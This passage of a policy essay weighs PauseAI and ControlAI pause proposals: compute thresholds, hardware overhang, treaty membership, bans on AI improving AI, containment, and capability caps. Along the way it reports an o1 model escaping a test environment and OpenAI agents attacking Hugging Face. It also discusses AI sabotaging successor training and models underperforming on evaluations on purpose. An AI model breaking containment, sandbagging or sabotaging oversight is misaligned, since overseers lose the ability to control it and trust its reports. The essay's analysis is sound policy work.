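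Other treaty drafts set the limit on training at widely different levels. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four proposals that would make training illegal above a given figure, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27. One of them, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), was co-written by PauseAI's founder. It keeps PauseAI's 10^25 and proposes enforcing a pause by restricting access to computing power. Even the highest of the four figures is only twice what Grok 4 used.

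Like the GPT-4 limit in the TIME essay, a line this low makes most sense to people who expect an intelligence explosion. But PauseAI also has a reason that doesn't depend on one. Its undated page *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* argues that an early pause leaves room for imperfect enforcement and for algorithmic breakthroughs, which let developers do more with the same compute. That is a good reason for some safety margin, but its size should depend on how much cheating and progress one expects, and this one starts fifty times below a model that people already use.

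Regulators could instead tie the threshold to the largest run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Over the same period, the total above a fixed threshold of 10^25 would climb to between 103 and 306. A moving threshold suits reporting rules, but it can't define a pause, because a pause stops the largest run from growing. Someone who rejects the idea of a fast takeover but still wants a pause has to set a fixed threshold above today's models and lower it if better algorithms make smaller runs dangerous.

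PauseAI's limit on expected capabilities covers small models that turn out to be unusually capable. PauseAI admits that this limit is tricky to enforce, because developers can't easily predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. If capability rises smoothly, the previous model is a fairly good guide to the next, so the limit is more practical if AI develops slowly than if it develops quickly. An exam like MMLU is still a poor way to set the limit, because being able to answer questions about law or anatomy doesn't make a model dangerous.

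### Until when?

PauseAI would allow training above the limits only if developers can guarantee safety. If alignment is unsolvable, they could never do so, and the pause would be permanent. On its page about what might go wrong, PauseAI says training should not resume until there is a good enough consensus that we know how to align AI systems, however powerful.

Taken literally, this requires developers to know how to align a superintelligence before they train a model slightly better than GPT-4. That makes sense if a run meant to produce a slightly better model could set off an intelligence explosion. Without strong self-improvement, developers only need to know how to control the next model, and regulators can allow one step while still forbidding the one after it. In that case, a permanent ban on everything above GPT-4 isn't reasonable, but a permanent ban on AI that nobody could ever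 control still is, because losing control slowly could be just as final as losing it fast.

PauseAI takes seriously Nick Bostrom's worry that AI might become permanently taboo, leaving humanity without its benefits or its help against other dangers. In response, PauseAI states when development should resume, which is when building provably safe AI becomes possible. But a condition that nobody can meet amounts to a permanent ban. Engineers can't guarantee that a bridge will never fall, but governments let them build bridges because there is good evidence about the risk and one collapse doesn't end the world. If AI's mistakes are also survivable, governments can accept strong evidence of safety instead of a guarantee.

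### Who signs, and who gets a veto?

PauseAI wants every UN member state to sign because it still thinks nobody will pause for long while rivals carry on. Ordinary commercial rivalry is enough to make this true. But the argument applies only to countries that could compete. A country with no chip industry and no large data centres has little advantage to give up, and matters mainly because a company might move its machines there. UN membership also leaves out Taiwan, which PauseAI names alongside the United States and the Netherlands as controlling the supply of AI chips. The clause is sound if the members are the countries that can train frontier models, supply the chips or host the data centres. *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a rival treaty that would be effective as long as the United States and China joined.

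PauseAI has moved some way in this direction. In 2025 it called American and Chinese involvement crucial. Because normal treaties take years, it asked for a process that no single country could veto, but it also wanted buy-in from all countries, which is hard to get quickly. PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026) reports that in November 2026 about 90 people at the Brandenburg Gate called on Germany to start negotiations with other EU members and partners such as Britain.

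PauseAI thinks economic sanctions may be enough to deal with countries that break the treaty, but that military intervention might be necessary in extreme cases. Attacking another country over a training run is defensible, if at all, only when that run could give somebody control of the world. Without that possibility, PauseAI's reasons support sanctions much better than they support war.

Removing the dominance premise helps PauseAI's case that individual countries, above all the United States, should pause now without waiting for a treaty. If whoever builds superintelligence first can dominate everyone else, pausing alone is an enormous gamble. If the first builder can't do that, a country that pauses alone risks losing business and some military strength, but probably not its independence.

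The dominance premise matters most for the demand that even safe superintelligence must be under democratic control. PauseAI's reason is that it would be "too powerful to be controlled by a single company or country". Without that premise, the reason still applies to companies, because of the power a company could gain at home, but not to countries. By April 2026, PauseAI (2026) had made the part about countries much stronger, proposing that a sufficiently large coalition of countries could veto any deployment of a safe superhuman system, including the instructions it receives or the values its makers instil. If such a system were one strong asset among several, it is hard to see why foreign governments should have a say in its instructions, since they have no say in where other countries aim their nuclear missiles. Many of the governments in such a coalition would also not be democratic.

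### Algorithms and chips

PauseAI worries that, in the long term, training will keep getting cheaper until someone can build a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on consumer hardware, where no inspector would find it. It suggests that governments consider limiting the publication of new algorithms and the progress of computer hardware.

The limit on publication is supposed to "minimize the risk of a sudden capability jump". PauseAI's example is the Transformer, the design behind nearly all recent progress in AI, which Google researchers published in 2017. OpenAI then needed three years and vastly more computing power to get to GPT-3, and ChatGPT came two years after that. This was quick, but it gave people years to see what was coming. A jump caused by a human discovery also wouldn't be recursive self-improvement. But it is alarming because people might lose the ability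 to control a model before they notice, and that worry is close to the fear of a fast takeover.

A ban on publishing could also widen the lead of a company that discovers a better method, because the company can go on using it while its rivals can't. This should worry people who believe in decisive strategic advantage more than people who don't.

A narrower limit on publishing would still make sense if AI improved slowly. PauseAI also mentions methods for training a model across many scattered computers, which would let developers get around inspections of large data centres and so undermine a compute limit however slowly AI improved. In 2024 PauseAI compared enforcement to government bans on illegal pornography. By 2026 it was pointing to biosecurity, where it says limits on publishing dangerous research have worked quite well. The newer comparison fits a narrow rule better, because a biologist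 can withhold a particular dangerous result while the rest of the field goes on publishing.

The hardware clause addresses a distant problem. In 2024 PauseAI put the cost of training a GPT-3-sized model in the millions of dollars. For that cost to fall from a few million dollars to a few thousand, the computing power a dollar buys would have to grow about 1,000-fold, or double ten times. At one doubling every 2.5 years, the rate PauseAI quotes for 2006 to 2021, that would take 25 years. Better algorithms would shorten the wait, but GPT-3 is also very far from superintelligence. A ban that lasts for decades would eventually face this problem even if AI improved slowly, so some form of the clause is justified. But governments could wait, and then restrict only chips designed for AI. Restricting PauseAI's examples, which include lithography, photonic chips and quantum computing, would hold back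 every kind of computing.

### Would a pause backfire?

PauseAI has another reason to care about chips. In Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher argues that a pause could produce the fast takeoff that its supporters fear. Belrose uses "fast takeoff" for a scenario in which one or a few AIs rapidly and discontinuously become more capable, concentrating immense power in their hands. The argument runs like this:

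1. Gradual progress lets developers learn by trial and error, and use well-tested AI to help align the next model.
2. A fast takeoff doesn't, so almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI comes from fast takeoff.
3. Takeoff will be slow by default, partly because each further increase in computing power brings a smaller gain.
4. During a pause on training, chips would keep improving. When it ended, labs could use all the accumulated improvement at once, and capabilities would jump.

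The accumulated improvement is called a hardware overhang. Belrose calculates that at one doubling every 2.5 years, chips would deliver at least 16 times as much computation per dollar after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty.

PauseAI quotes this calculation on its site and calls it "a serious concern", though it thinks there are strong arguments that an overhang is unlikely. It responds that it also supports pausing hardware improvements, and that nobody should press "play" before we know how to build safe AI, whatever the hardware. The first response goes further than the proposal, which only asks governments to consider hardware limits as a long-term policy. The second works if governments end the pause deliberately, but if the treaty collapses because one country withdraws, labs will start training again with better chips and no solution to alignment.

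Epoch finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, mostly because companies spend more. We can use that rate to convert Belrose's overhang into months of ordinary growth, which shows how big the jump would be.

| Length of pause | Extra compute per dollar | Ordinary growth that would add as much |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.3 times | about 6 months |
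| 10 years | 16 times | about 21 months |
| 20 years | 256 times | about 41 months |

So a lab that spent as much after a ten-year pause as before it would get a little under two years' worth of growth at once, which is a large step but hardly an explosion. The jump could be bigger if companies also spent far more than before, or if researchers had kept improving algorithms on smaller models during the pause. In a discussion of *Against argument from overhang risk*, one commenter extrapolated from gaming graphics cards to 64 times as much compute after only three years. Even that equals about 31 months of ordinary growth, so after a 36-month pause the lab would still be slightly behind where it would have been without one.

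*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* finds no precedents for overhang. This is only mildly reassuring, because the world has rarely paused a technology while its main ingredient kept getting cheaper. A more important question, raised in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, is whether a lab that resumes would catch up with the old trend or continue at the old rate from where it stopped. Only catching up would produce a jump. Governments could soften the jump by raising the compute limit in stages. Belrose agrees that this would help but doubts that politicians would manage it.

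Belrose argues that takeoff won't be fast without a pause. But the overhang argument assumes that a sudden increase in compute could make it fast, and that the catastrophe would come from a fast takeoff. Someone who gives fast takeover no chance even after a pause can't use the argument to predict disaster. Belrose's own reason for expecting slow progress also counts against a dramatic jump. If a model's error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, sixteen times the compute would cut the error by only about 13%. This isn't conclusive, because small cuts in error sometimes bring large gains in ability. A milder worry remains that progress would come in bigger steps, with fewer chances to learn between them.

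The rest of Belrose's case holds up much better. A pause that covers only some countries could drive AI work underground or abroad, to people who care less about safety. PauseAI answers that its pause would be international, but Belrose thinks a global pause is very unlikely and would need enforcement powers that could lead to permanent tyranny. Neither position depends on how fast AI improves.

Belrose also argues that alignment researchers need capable models to work on. Before GPT-3 they had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and Belrose says the theory they produced was of little use. PauseAI replies that its agency could approve certain training runs, which would let researchers learn from bigger systems "if we can assure their safety". But researchers want the bigger system partly to find out whether their safety methods work on it. Refusing approval is still the cautious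 choice if a single run could end in a takeover. Otherwise, the agency could license a somewhat larger model for study in a secure facility, without promising to allow its release.

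## October 2024: the four prohibitions in ControlAI's A Narrow Path

ControlAI wrote *A Narrow Path* to answer a practical question: if AI poses an extinction risk, what would actually solve the problem for at least twenty years? Under the plan, countries first pass laws that stop anyone from building superintelligence. They then set up international institutions so that rivalry doesn't wreck those laws, and finally develop the science they would need to build powerful AI that people can control. The laws have to secure four conditions:

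1. No AIs improve other AIs.
2. No AIs can break out of their environment.
3. No AIs are unbounded, meaning that their developers can't say in advance what they will and won't be able to do.
4. No AIs reach a superhuman level of general intelligence.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, consider *A Narrow Path* one of the few plans for a halt that are detailed enough to assess. Their summary of it in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes three kinds of rule: bans on dangerous capabilities such as self-improvement, mandatory safety justifications, and licences based on compute.

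### Why assume extinction?

ControlAI takes the extinction risk as given, so we can't test the plan's conditions without knowing why ControlAI believes in that risk. The introduction briefly argues that nobody has a method for controlling something more intelligent than humans, that nobody can predict how intelligent an AI will be before building it, and that the ways of measuring its intelligence afterwards are poor. It also cites warnings from world leaders, scientists and AI executives. One reader who checked the introduction's factual claims when the plan came out thought about half had proper support. The warnings mostly held up, but ControlAI's source for the claim that AI can rival humanity was an article about giving ChatGPT an IQ test.

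Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, makes the case at greater length in a podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. Companies are trying to build AI that is smarter than humans across a general range of tasks, and might succeed within three to fifteen years.
2. Developers grow these systems through training instead of designing them, so they can't say beforehand what a system will be able to do.
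3. Training on human feedback rewards good behaviour without showing what happens inside the system, which might behave differently in a new setting.
4. The systems will be agents that act on their own, and are better thought of as adversaries than as weapons.
5. Even if one company learned to control its system, its rivals might release systems they couldn't control.

Miotti concludes that extinction is the default outcome, and none of the five steps depends on AI improving itself. He says that AI improving AI would make training on human feedback even less adequate, but that the exact date of superintelligence matters much less than the unsolved problem of controlling it. Barnett and colleagues likewise write that a very fast transition would make the risks worse, which implies that the risks exist even without one.

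The argument has a gap between step 5 and the conclusion. A system that nobody can predict might just be unreliable, and Miotti says little about why it would push all humans aside. PauseAI fills this gap by arguing that control of the world helps with almost any goal, and ControlAI needs a similar argument.

The dominance premise matters more here than self-improvement. Miotti says that if anyone develops superintelligence now, humanity loses and the only winner is the superintelligence. If several such systems kept each other in check, ControlAI, like PauseAI, would have to add that the systems could still displace humans together. But the argument doesn't require one country to dominate the rest. Miotti thinks any such attempt would lead to war, quite possibly nuclear war.

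So the assumption still holds without strong self-improvement, and it holds without a dominant system if ControlAI adds that extra step. The table lists the verdict on each condition when both premises are false.

| Condition | What ControlAI wants to prevent | Main policy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AIs improving AIs | One trained AI considerably helping to build another | Ban | Stands with a narrower scope |
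| No breakout | An AI getting out of the environment its developer chose | Ban, with the burden of proof on the developer | Stands |
| No unbounded AIs | Dangerous abilities that the developer couldn't rule out | Safety justification | Stands |
| Cap on general intelligence | AI surpassing humans at general tasks | Ban on superintelligence, plus licences triggered by compute or by a comparison with remote workers | Stands with changed terms |

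### AIs that improve AIs

The ban on AIs improving AIs would stop what ControlAI calls "found systems" from improving other found systems. A found system, such as ChatGPT, is produced by mathematical optimisation, whereas programmers write ordinary software line by line. People could still improve AI themselves and use handwritten programs to optimise other handwritten programs. Miotti says Nvidia could also keep using AI to design chips, and an AI lab could have an AI transcribe its meetings. The clear case he wants to prevent is GPT-4 "considerably" helping to develop GPT-5.

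Miotti argues the ban is necessary because AI that can improve AI could get around any other limit. A regulator might approve a system that then helps produce a much more dangerous one. If this happened at machine speed, people couldn't keep up, and an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could follow. He also says the danger grows as people hand over more of this work to a machine they don't understand.

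Without strong self-improvement, the worry about speed disappears, and the worry about getting around limits becomes much weaker. Suppose each new model takes a year to build and is somewhat better than the last. Before the company uses a new model to build the next one, the regulator can check whether it can break out, whether its developer can bound it and whether it is approaching the cap. The other three conditions would then provide most of the protection.

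A reader made a similar objection in October 2024, on a forum where ControlAI had posted the plan. The reader suspected that the ban on AIs improving AIs wasn't worth including, because it addressed few threats that the rest of the plan didn't, or addressed them ineffectively. The reader also suspected that the ban would be either too unpopular to introduce or, if governments weakened it, no longer useful. The reader preferred a less demanding plan that kept the other three conditions and relied more on responding to dangers as they appeared.

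ControlAI replied that its definition was narrow because it applied only to AI found through optimisation, which it called a very small subset of all AI activities, and did not affect most harmless software. The counterargument was that nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT, is found through optimisation, so the rule was still fairly onerous.

Both sides are right about the part they discuss. Very few people who use ChatGPT are using it to build another AI, so the ban would leave most users alone, but it would restrict the work AI companies care about most. ControlAI's reply addresses only the burden of the ban, and ControlAI doesn't say which threats the ban would stop that the other three conditions would miss. It would have a good answer if AI can improve itself in a sudden burst, because a company could then go from a permitted model to a forbidden one before any inspector came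 back. If AI can't improve that suddenly, the objection is much stronger.

The remaining argument is about handing work over to machines. If an AI writes the code that trains its successor, it could introduce a flaw that nobody notices, and the successor could pass the flaw on. This could happen over ten years as easily as over ten weeks. This risk justifies keeping people in charge of the work, but not forbidding all considerable help from AI.

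According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), an international group of scientists had already proposed a narrower rule of this kind in 2024: no AI should improve itself or other AIs without explicit human approval and assistance. The rule's weakness, according to the paper, is that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. For example, it is unclear whether an engineer who clicks "accept" on ten thousand lines of code has meaningfully approved them.

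IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a more gradual approach called "pacing". Regulators would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company passed a threshold, it would face incentives to move computing power and staff to spreading the benefits of existing AI or making automated research safer. This suits people who reject the idea that AI will strongly improve itself, since it lets AI do research until there is some sign of danger. Anyone who expects an intelligence explosion will worry that the sign would come too late.

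In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) goes further and doubts that AI would want to improve itself. Salib argues that an AI able to do so would have the same reason as humans to fear a more capable successor. If this makes self-improvement less likely than most people assume, Salib concludes, regulators should put more effort into other risks. That would make ControlAI's ban less urgent. However, in Miotti's example a company tells GPT-4 to help build GPT-5, and GPT-4's wishes matter only if it refuses or cheats. An AI that feared its successor might well cheat, by sabotaging the work or trying to give the successor its own goals. So Salib's argument weakens the case for banning AI research by AI, but strengthens the case for watching it closely.

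Monitoring uncontrolled automated research requires different measures from limiting training compute. Barnett and colleagues class this research as a problem of inference, meaning running models that developers have already trained. A limit on new training runs wouldn't stop an existing model from working out better algorithms. They think companies could already ban such research in the rules they give their models, but that monitoring researchers' computers would take significant further effort. The first option is easier, but a company could later change its own rules.

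### Does AI-written training code count?

Suppose a language model writes 90% of the code that a lab uses to train its next model, and engineers review the code before running it. Whether this breaks ControlAI's rule depends on the answers to three questions.

Is the model doing the writing a found system? Yes, because optimisation produced it.

Is it improving another found system? Read very literally, no. Training code is ordinary software, and the model is only writing software. But the whole purpose of that software is to produce a found system, and better code produces a better one. A rule that ignored this would miss the very thing it was meant to stop. (Labs also use one model to grade another's answers during training. That fits the definition more plainly, because one found system is then directly shaping another.)

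The 90% figure doesn't settle whether the help is considerable. If writing code takes up 40% of the time needed to develop a model, and the AI does 90% of it instantly, the project takes 64% as long and so goes about 1.6 times as fast. If the AI did 90% of *all* the work, including choosing experiments and interpreting results, the project would go ten times as fast. Reviewing code and waiting for training runs would reduce both figures. Still, even the smaller speed-up would save a lab more than four months a year, which most people would call considerable.

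On the most natural reading, then, the ban covers AI-written training code. Miotti was less definite when the interviewer asked about an OpenAI researcher who generates code with a language model. He called it a matter of degree, said companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI were already using their models to speed up their engineers, and left the edge cases to the courts.

Two years later, models write most of the leading labs' new code, so this is no longer an edge case. If courts decided that this broke the rule, they would outlaw the normal way of working at every leading lab, making the rule "too unpopular", in the reader's words. If they allowed it because a human reviews the code, a lab could hand over nearly everything else on the same terms, making the rule "too weak". ControlAI could avoid both problems by specifying what the human has to do. For example, a lab might have to show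 that its staff understand each change to how it trains a model and could carry on without the AI. That would be a rule about oversight, and it would make sense at any speed of progress.

### Breaking out

Miotti argues for the second condition on the grounds that an AI that can leave its environment makes the other safeguards useless, just as a cell is useless if the prisoner can open the door. His example comes from OpenAI's September 2024 report on tests of its o1 model. OpenAI had given the model a computer security challenge that turned out to be broken. By Miotti's account, the model gained control of the virtual machine running the test, started a new environment and solved the challenge there. It got through one layer of containment but did not leave the server.

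Neither this example nor the later attack on Hugging Face involves self-improvement or world domination. A single system can cause a local loss of control, and one such loss is enough to justify a rule about containment, so the second condition still holds.

The word "capable" needs care, because whether an AI can break out depends on its sandbox as much as on the AI. A model that is good at finding security holes can probably escape from a badly built sandbox, and banning every such model would also take away a useful tool for fixing those holes. Miotti's version is more reasonable because developers could keep such a model if they removed or constrained the ability. Independent inspectors would decide whether a breakout had happened, because companies tend to argue about what counts.

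There is a practical reason to focus on containment: researchers don't yet understand well enough how a model's own abilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) therefore deals mainly with external factors, such as the use a developer intends for a system and the environment it runs in. Inspectors can already check some of these factors, such as whether a model has internet access.

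ControlAI later extended the condition to access that a developer grants on purpose. The ban in its brief for governments, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, covers access to outside systems and networks "even with authorisation" if the regulator considers the degree or scope of that access unsafe by design. This is sensible, because people will probably give AIs more access than AIs could steal. The podcast's host wondered whether a model with access to somebody's email and calendar might buy itself more computing power on Amazon.

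Miotti argues that competition pushes companies to give their AI free access to everything, because that makes it more useful in the short term. This is his answer to the objection that companies already have good reason to contain their AI, since a hedge fund whose trading model breaks the law ends up in court. He sees a strong case for liability but also wants binding rules. The breakouts at OpenAI and other labs since then suggest he was right not to rely on companies' self-interest.

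ControlAI's brief would let the regulator delete the AI systems of a developer who breaks any of the prohibitions, and even bring criminal charges. Without the threat of a takeover, the punishment should depend on the damage. These penalties would be an odd response to a model that got through one layer of a faulty test, unless the next escape could lead to a takeover that couldn't be reversed.

### Abilities that nobody can rule out

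For ControlAI's third condition, Miotti wants developers to be able to state, before they deploy a system, what it will and won't be able to do in given circumstances. Engineers can calculate how many cars a bridge will carry before they build it, but AI developers can't do anything similar for a general model, and may still be discovering what it can do a year after testing it.

Some systems already meet this standard. A developer can be confident that a program trained only on cancer scans, with no way of running code, won't hack anything. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is better than any human at its task, but it outputs only protein structures. Miotti thinks general systems could qualify too, for example if a developer proved that a model was never trained on any chemistry and hadn't worked it out from other material. He would let developers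 choose the method, and would require a very confident estimate rather than certainty.

The third condition applies to dangerous or illegal abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. That danger depends on neither premise, because the bad intentions come from the person misusing the AI. A single uncontrolled system with hacking skills is also enough to cause concern. The condition therefore stands, and it may be the one that depends least on a fast takeover.

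The condition is also very demanding. Testing can show that a model has an ability, but it's much harder to show that a model lacks one, particularly since users keep finding new ways to get more out of models. Taken strictly, the condition would probably keep every current frontier model off the market. Slow progress makes the condition a little easier to meet, because years of experience with a similar predecessor count as evidence.

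ControlAI's brief differs from what Miotti described in the interview. It defines an unbounded AI as one without a safety case, which is a robust argument for why the AI *won't use* the capabilities of concern. A model could know how to make nerve gas and still pass if its developer could show that it would reliably refuse to explain. Showing this is easier than proving that the model lacks the knowledge, but for weapons the brief's standard is less safe than the interview's. It depends on understanding what a model is inclined to do, which Miotti says nobody understands, and it does little about theft, since a thief can try to train the refusals away.

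In a June 2025 hackathon entry, summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, one of the first things Gideon Daniel Giftson tried to fix was the plan's vague definitions. Giftson reviewed all six policies in the plan's first phase and found the rules on capabilities technically unsound. But Giftson proposed something stricter than ControlAI did, a moratorium on general AI systems until the tools for analysing them catch up.

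### The cap

The other three conditions protect the fourth. Ideally, Miotti says, scientists would know the level at which intelligence becomes superintelligence, and governments would draw a line a safe distance below it. Nobody knows that level or has a good way to measure intelligence, so ControlAI uses computing power and a comparison with human workers as stand-ins.

*Taking control*, a 2023 proposal that Miotti co-wrote, shows how compute thresholds can work as a cap. Development below the lower "danger" threshold would be unregulated, development between the danger and moratorium thresholds would be regulated, and development above the moratorium threshold would be illegal. An international body would update both thresholds as algorithms improved.

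ControlAI's later brief has figures, but they say when a company needs a licence, not where development must stop. A developer needs one to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, the same number that PauseAI uses for an outright ban. A data centre needs one if it can perform more than 10^17 FLOP per second, which takes only about a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips. Dividing the first figure by the second shows how they fit together:

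10^25 FLOP ÷ 10^17 FLOP per second = 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years

So a data centre just small enough to avoid a licence would need more than three years at full speed to train a model that required a licence, and about 160 years to match Grok 4. In the interview, Miotti also proposes a hard limit on the size of any data centre, for the same reason. Anyone trying to cheat would have to smuggle in chips or wait years, and governments could work out in advance how long they had.

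Compute doesn't measure improvements in algorithms, so Miotti adds a test. Evaluators would give an AI the same tasks as remote workers, and if it outperformed them, the law would treat it as having crossed a compute threshold. This is a much better measure than an exam like MMLU because it uses work that somebody would pay for. It could still miss an AI that underperforms on purpose, a problem that a reviewer credited Giftson with raising.

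Miotti's reason for choosing human workers as the yardstick depends heavily on AI's ability to greatly improve itself. He argues that humans can develop AI, so an AI as competent as a human could do it too, and much faster. Once AI reaches that point, "we are in the danger territory". If human-level AI leads to superintelligence within months, AI would outperform, in quick succession, an average remote worker, the best expert in every field, and all of humanity combined, so it makes no difference which of these thresholds the law uses.

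Miotti describes superintelligence at different points as smarter than humans, smarter than any human and smarter than most humans combined. The brief's requirement that AI not "surpass human intelligence in general tasks" could mean any of these. If progress is slow, decades might separate these thresholds, so the law has to specify one. The choice would matter enormously to the economy. Miotti expects AI to automate the vast majority of labour during the twenty years without superintelligence. It is hard to see how AI could do that while remaining worse than ordinary remote workers, unless thousands of narrow systems each took over one kind of job.

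Justifying a cap also requires a reason to think superhuman AI would be dangerous even if it arrived slowly. Miotti's best reason, like PauseAI's, is that nobody knows how to control such AI, and slow progress doesn't guarantee that anyone will learn. This is enough to support a ban on AI clearly beyond human control, but it gives less support to a fixed limit at human level, because regulators could instead raise the limit gradually.

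Capping intelligence alone may also be a mistake. In *Close the Gates*, Aguirre (2023), a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues for stopping at a similar point, short of superhuman general-purpose AI. His later plan, as Barnett and colleagues summarise it, considers autonomy and generality as well as intelligence, and would make developers more liable when a system has all three. This fits a slow world better, because an AI that surpasses every human at mathematics but can't act on its own is less of a threat than a competent one that can.

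If Karnofsky is right that hundreds of millions of AIs no smarter than humans could together defeat humanity, a cap at human level is too high for safety, however slowly AI improves, unless governments also limit how many copies can run. ControlAI's limits on data centres do a little to restrict the number of copies, but far less than they do to restrict training. Suppose that a model with 100 billion active parameters could do expert research, that it needs 2 FLOP per parameter to produce a token, and that a data centre achieves a tenth of its theoretical speed. A data centre with a hundred chips, just below the threshold at which ControlAI would require a licence, could then produce about 4.3 billion tokens a day. Chan and colleagues use a figure of 500,000 tokens for a day's research, so this would be enough for roughly 8,600 automated researchers.

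## October 2024: enforcing ControlAI's ban for twenty years

In the first phase of *A Narrow Path*, a national regulator in each country enforces its laws against superintelligence. In the second, a treaty adds an international commission, a tribunal and a joint research body called GUARD. The third phase is for developing science, above all a way to measure intelligence, so that governments can eventually tell what is safe to build.

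### Licences and off switches

ControlAI wants the regulators to be independent of politicians, and it wants them to have drastic powers. They could stop a training run or a whole project, cancel a company's licence for good, dismiss the team responsible and prosecute individuals. As a last resort, they could dissolve the company and auction its assets. (They would presumably leave the forbidden model out of the sale.)

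ControlAI writes in *Designing the DIP* that its later campaign, the Direct Institutional Plan, applies the same principles. The campaign's brief for governments proposes three licences. To train a large model, a developer would have to explain how it would shut the system down if the risk became unacceptable. To run a large data centre, a company would have to track its chips and check who its customers are. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would also need a licence, which would be approved automatically unless the application made the model significantly more capable.

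The application licence deals with a problem that exists however fast AI progresses. A harmless chatbot can become much more dangerous once somebody connects it to other software and lets it act on its own. But so many firms build on frontier models that nearly all of them would need automatic approval, and somebody would still have to decide what counts as "significantly".

In the American version, ControlAI puts commissioners from both parties in charge and suggests funding the agency through fees from the companies it regulates, as the Food and Drug Administration does. Relying on fees is awkward because an agency that did what ControlAI wants might have to refuse its biggest applicants and lose their fees, whereas the FDA expects to approve many drugs a year. A wording error in the American text also bars the development of AI systems "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", which,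 read literally, permits only the systems that ControlAI most wants to stop.

Under the original plan, the regulator could order the developer or the company running the computers to switch the model off in an emergency. One commenter on *A Narrow Path* worried that companies would hesitate because a shutdown is expensive. The commenter suggested giving the regulator the switch and letting companies sue for damages if it used the switch needlessly, and guessed that ControlAI meant to do something like this later, through controls built into the chips.

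If a takeover could happen within days, that hesitation might be fatal. But an off switch would also have been useful against the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the case for one doesn't depend on AI being able to take over the world. The shutdown power remains justified if progress is slow, and so do the licences, though with a higher compute threshold for training, for the reasons that apply to PauseAI's approval rule. Slow progress mainly gives companies more chance to argue their case before a shutdown. A regulator can hold a hearing about a model that has gradually passed a threshold, and reserve immediate shutdown for one that is breaking into other people's computers.

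### The 2023 treaty behind the cap

The cap on computing power predates the plan. In November 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. States would regulate AI systems trained with more than 10^21 FLOP and prohibit those trained with more than 10^24. Neither companies nor militaries could develop or possess a prohibited system. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which had then been on sale for eight months, was trained with about 21 times the permitted compute, so OpenAI would have had to delete it.

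Miotti and Wasil's reasons are much easier to defend than their threshold. In the preamble they mention AI that escapes control, people who misuse it, and races between countries and companies that make a catastrophe more likely. They don't mention runaway self-improvement or a single dominant system. But their threshold, like PauseAI's limit, is far too low for someone who expects slow progress.

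The 2023 draft was more flexible than *A Narrow Path* about time and membership. It would take effect 60 days after the second country ratified it. Members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit, and an international agency could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Members would have to show, in regular tests, that they could stop a training run before or immediately after it crossed the limit. One reader noticed that the treaty required countries to report "large concentrations" of hardware but never defined the term. ControlAI's later licence threshold for data centres partly fills that gap.

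A country could leave the treaty on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the rest, this clause would make the treaty close to worthless, because a member could stockpile chips, leave legally and race to build it. If it couldn't, a withdrawal would still be harmful, but the other countries would have six months to respond, and probably much longer before the country that left built anything they couldn't match.

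### One country stays out

ControlAI wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, so nearly every country that might try would have to join its treaty. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes the usual argument for this, that superintelligence developed anywhere on Earth threatens people everywhere.

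To see how much trouble one outsider could cause, suppose that all the leading countries sign and freeze the size of their largest training runs. A country that stays out starts with a twentieth of their compute and doubles it every six months. It needs log₂(20), or about 4.3, doublings to draw level:

6 months × log₂(20) ≈ 26 months

The result depends heavily on where the outsider starts and how quickly it can get chips.

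| Outsider's compute at the start | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 of the leaders' | 26 months | 52 months | 104 months |
| 1/100 | 40 months | 80 months | 159 months |
| 1/1,000 | 60 months | 120 months | 239 months |

Only a country that starts a thousand times below the frozen level and doubles its compute every two years would stay below that level for about twenty years. Better algorithms would shorten all these times. If they halved the compute needed for a given result each year, the 26 months would become about 17.

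After 26 months, the outsider has only what the leaders had when they stopped. If the leaders stopped just short of an intelligence explosion, and the first country to have one can dominate everyone else, a single outsider defeats the treaty even if every other country obeys it. Without the fast-takeover premises, the outsider couldn't turn its lead into control of the world. It would get a stronger AI industry and perhaps a serious accident, which could still be terrible for its neighbours, since a pathogen designed with AI can spread across borders.

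A freeze might itself let an outsider pull ahead, though. People who doubt that one country could dominate usually assume that its rivals would be close behind, but under this treaty the rivals would stop advancing. Five years after drawing level, an outsider that kept doubling its compute every six months would be using about 1,000 times as much as any member. So a partial coalition needs either a way to hold the outsider back, such as refusing to sell it chips, or permission to raise its own limits if the outsider passes them. If progress is slow, members would have years to do either. The demand for near-universal membership therefore becomes a demand for fewer members and one of these safeguards.

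### Why would a country join?

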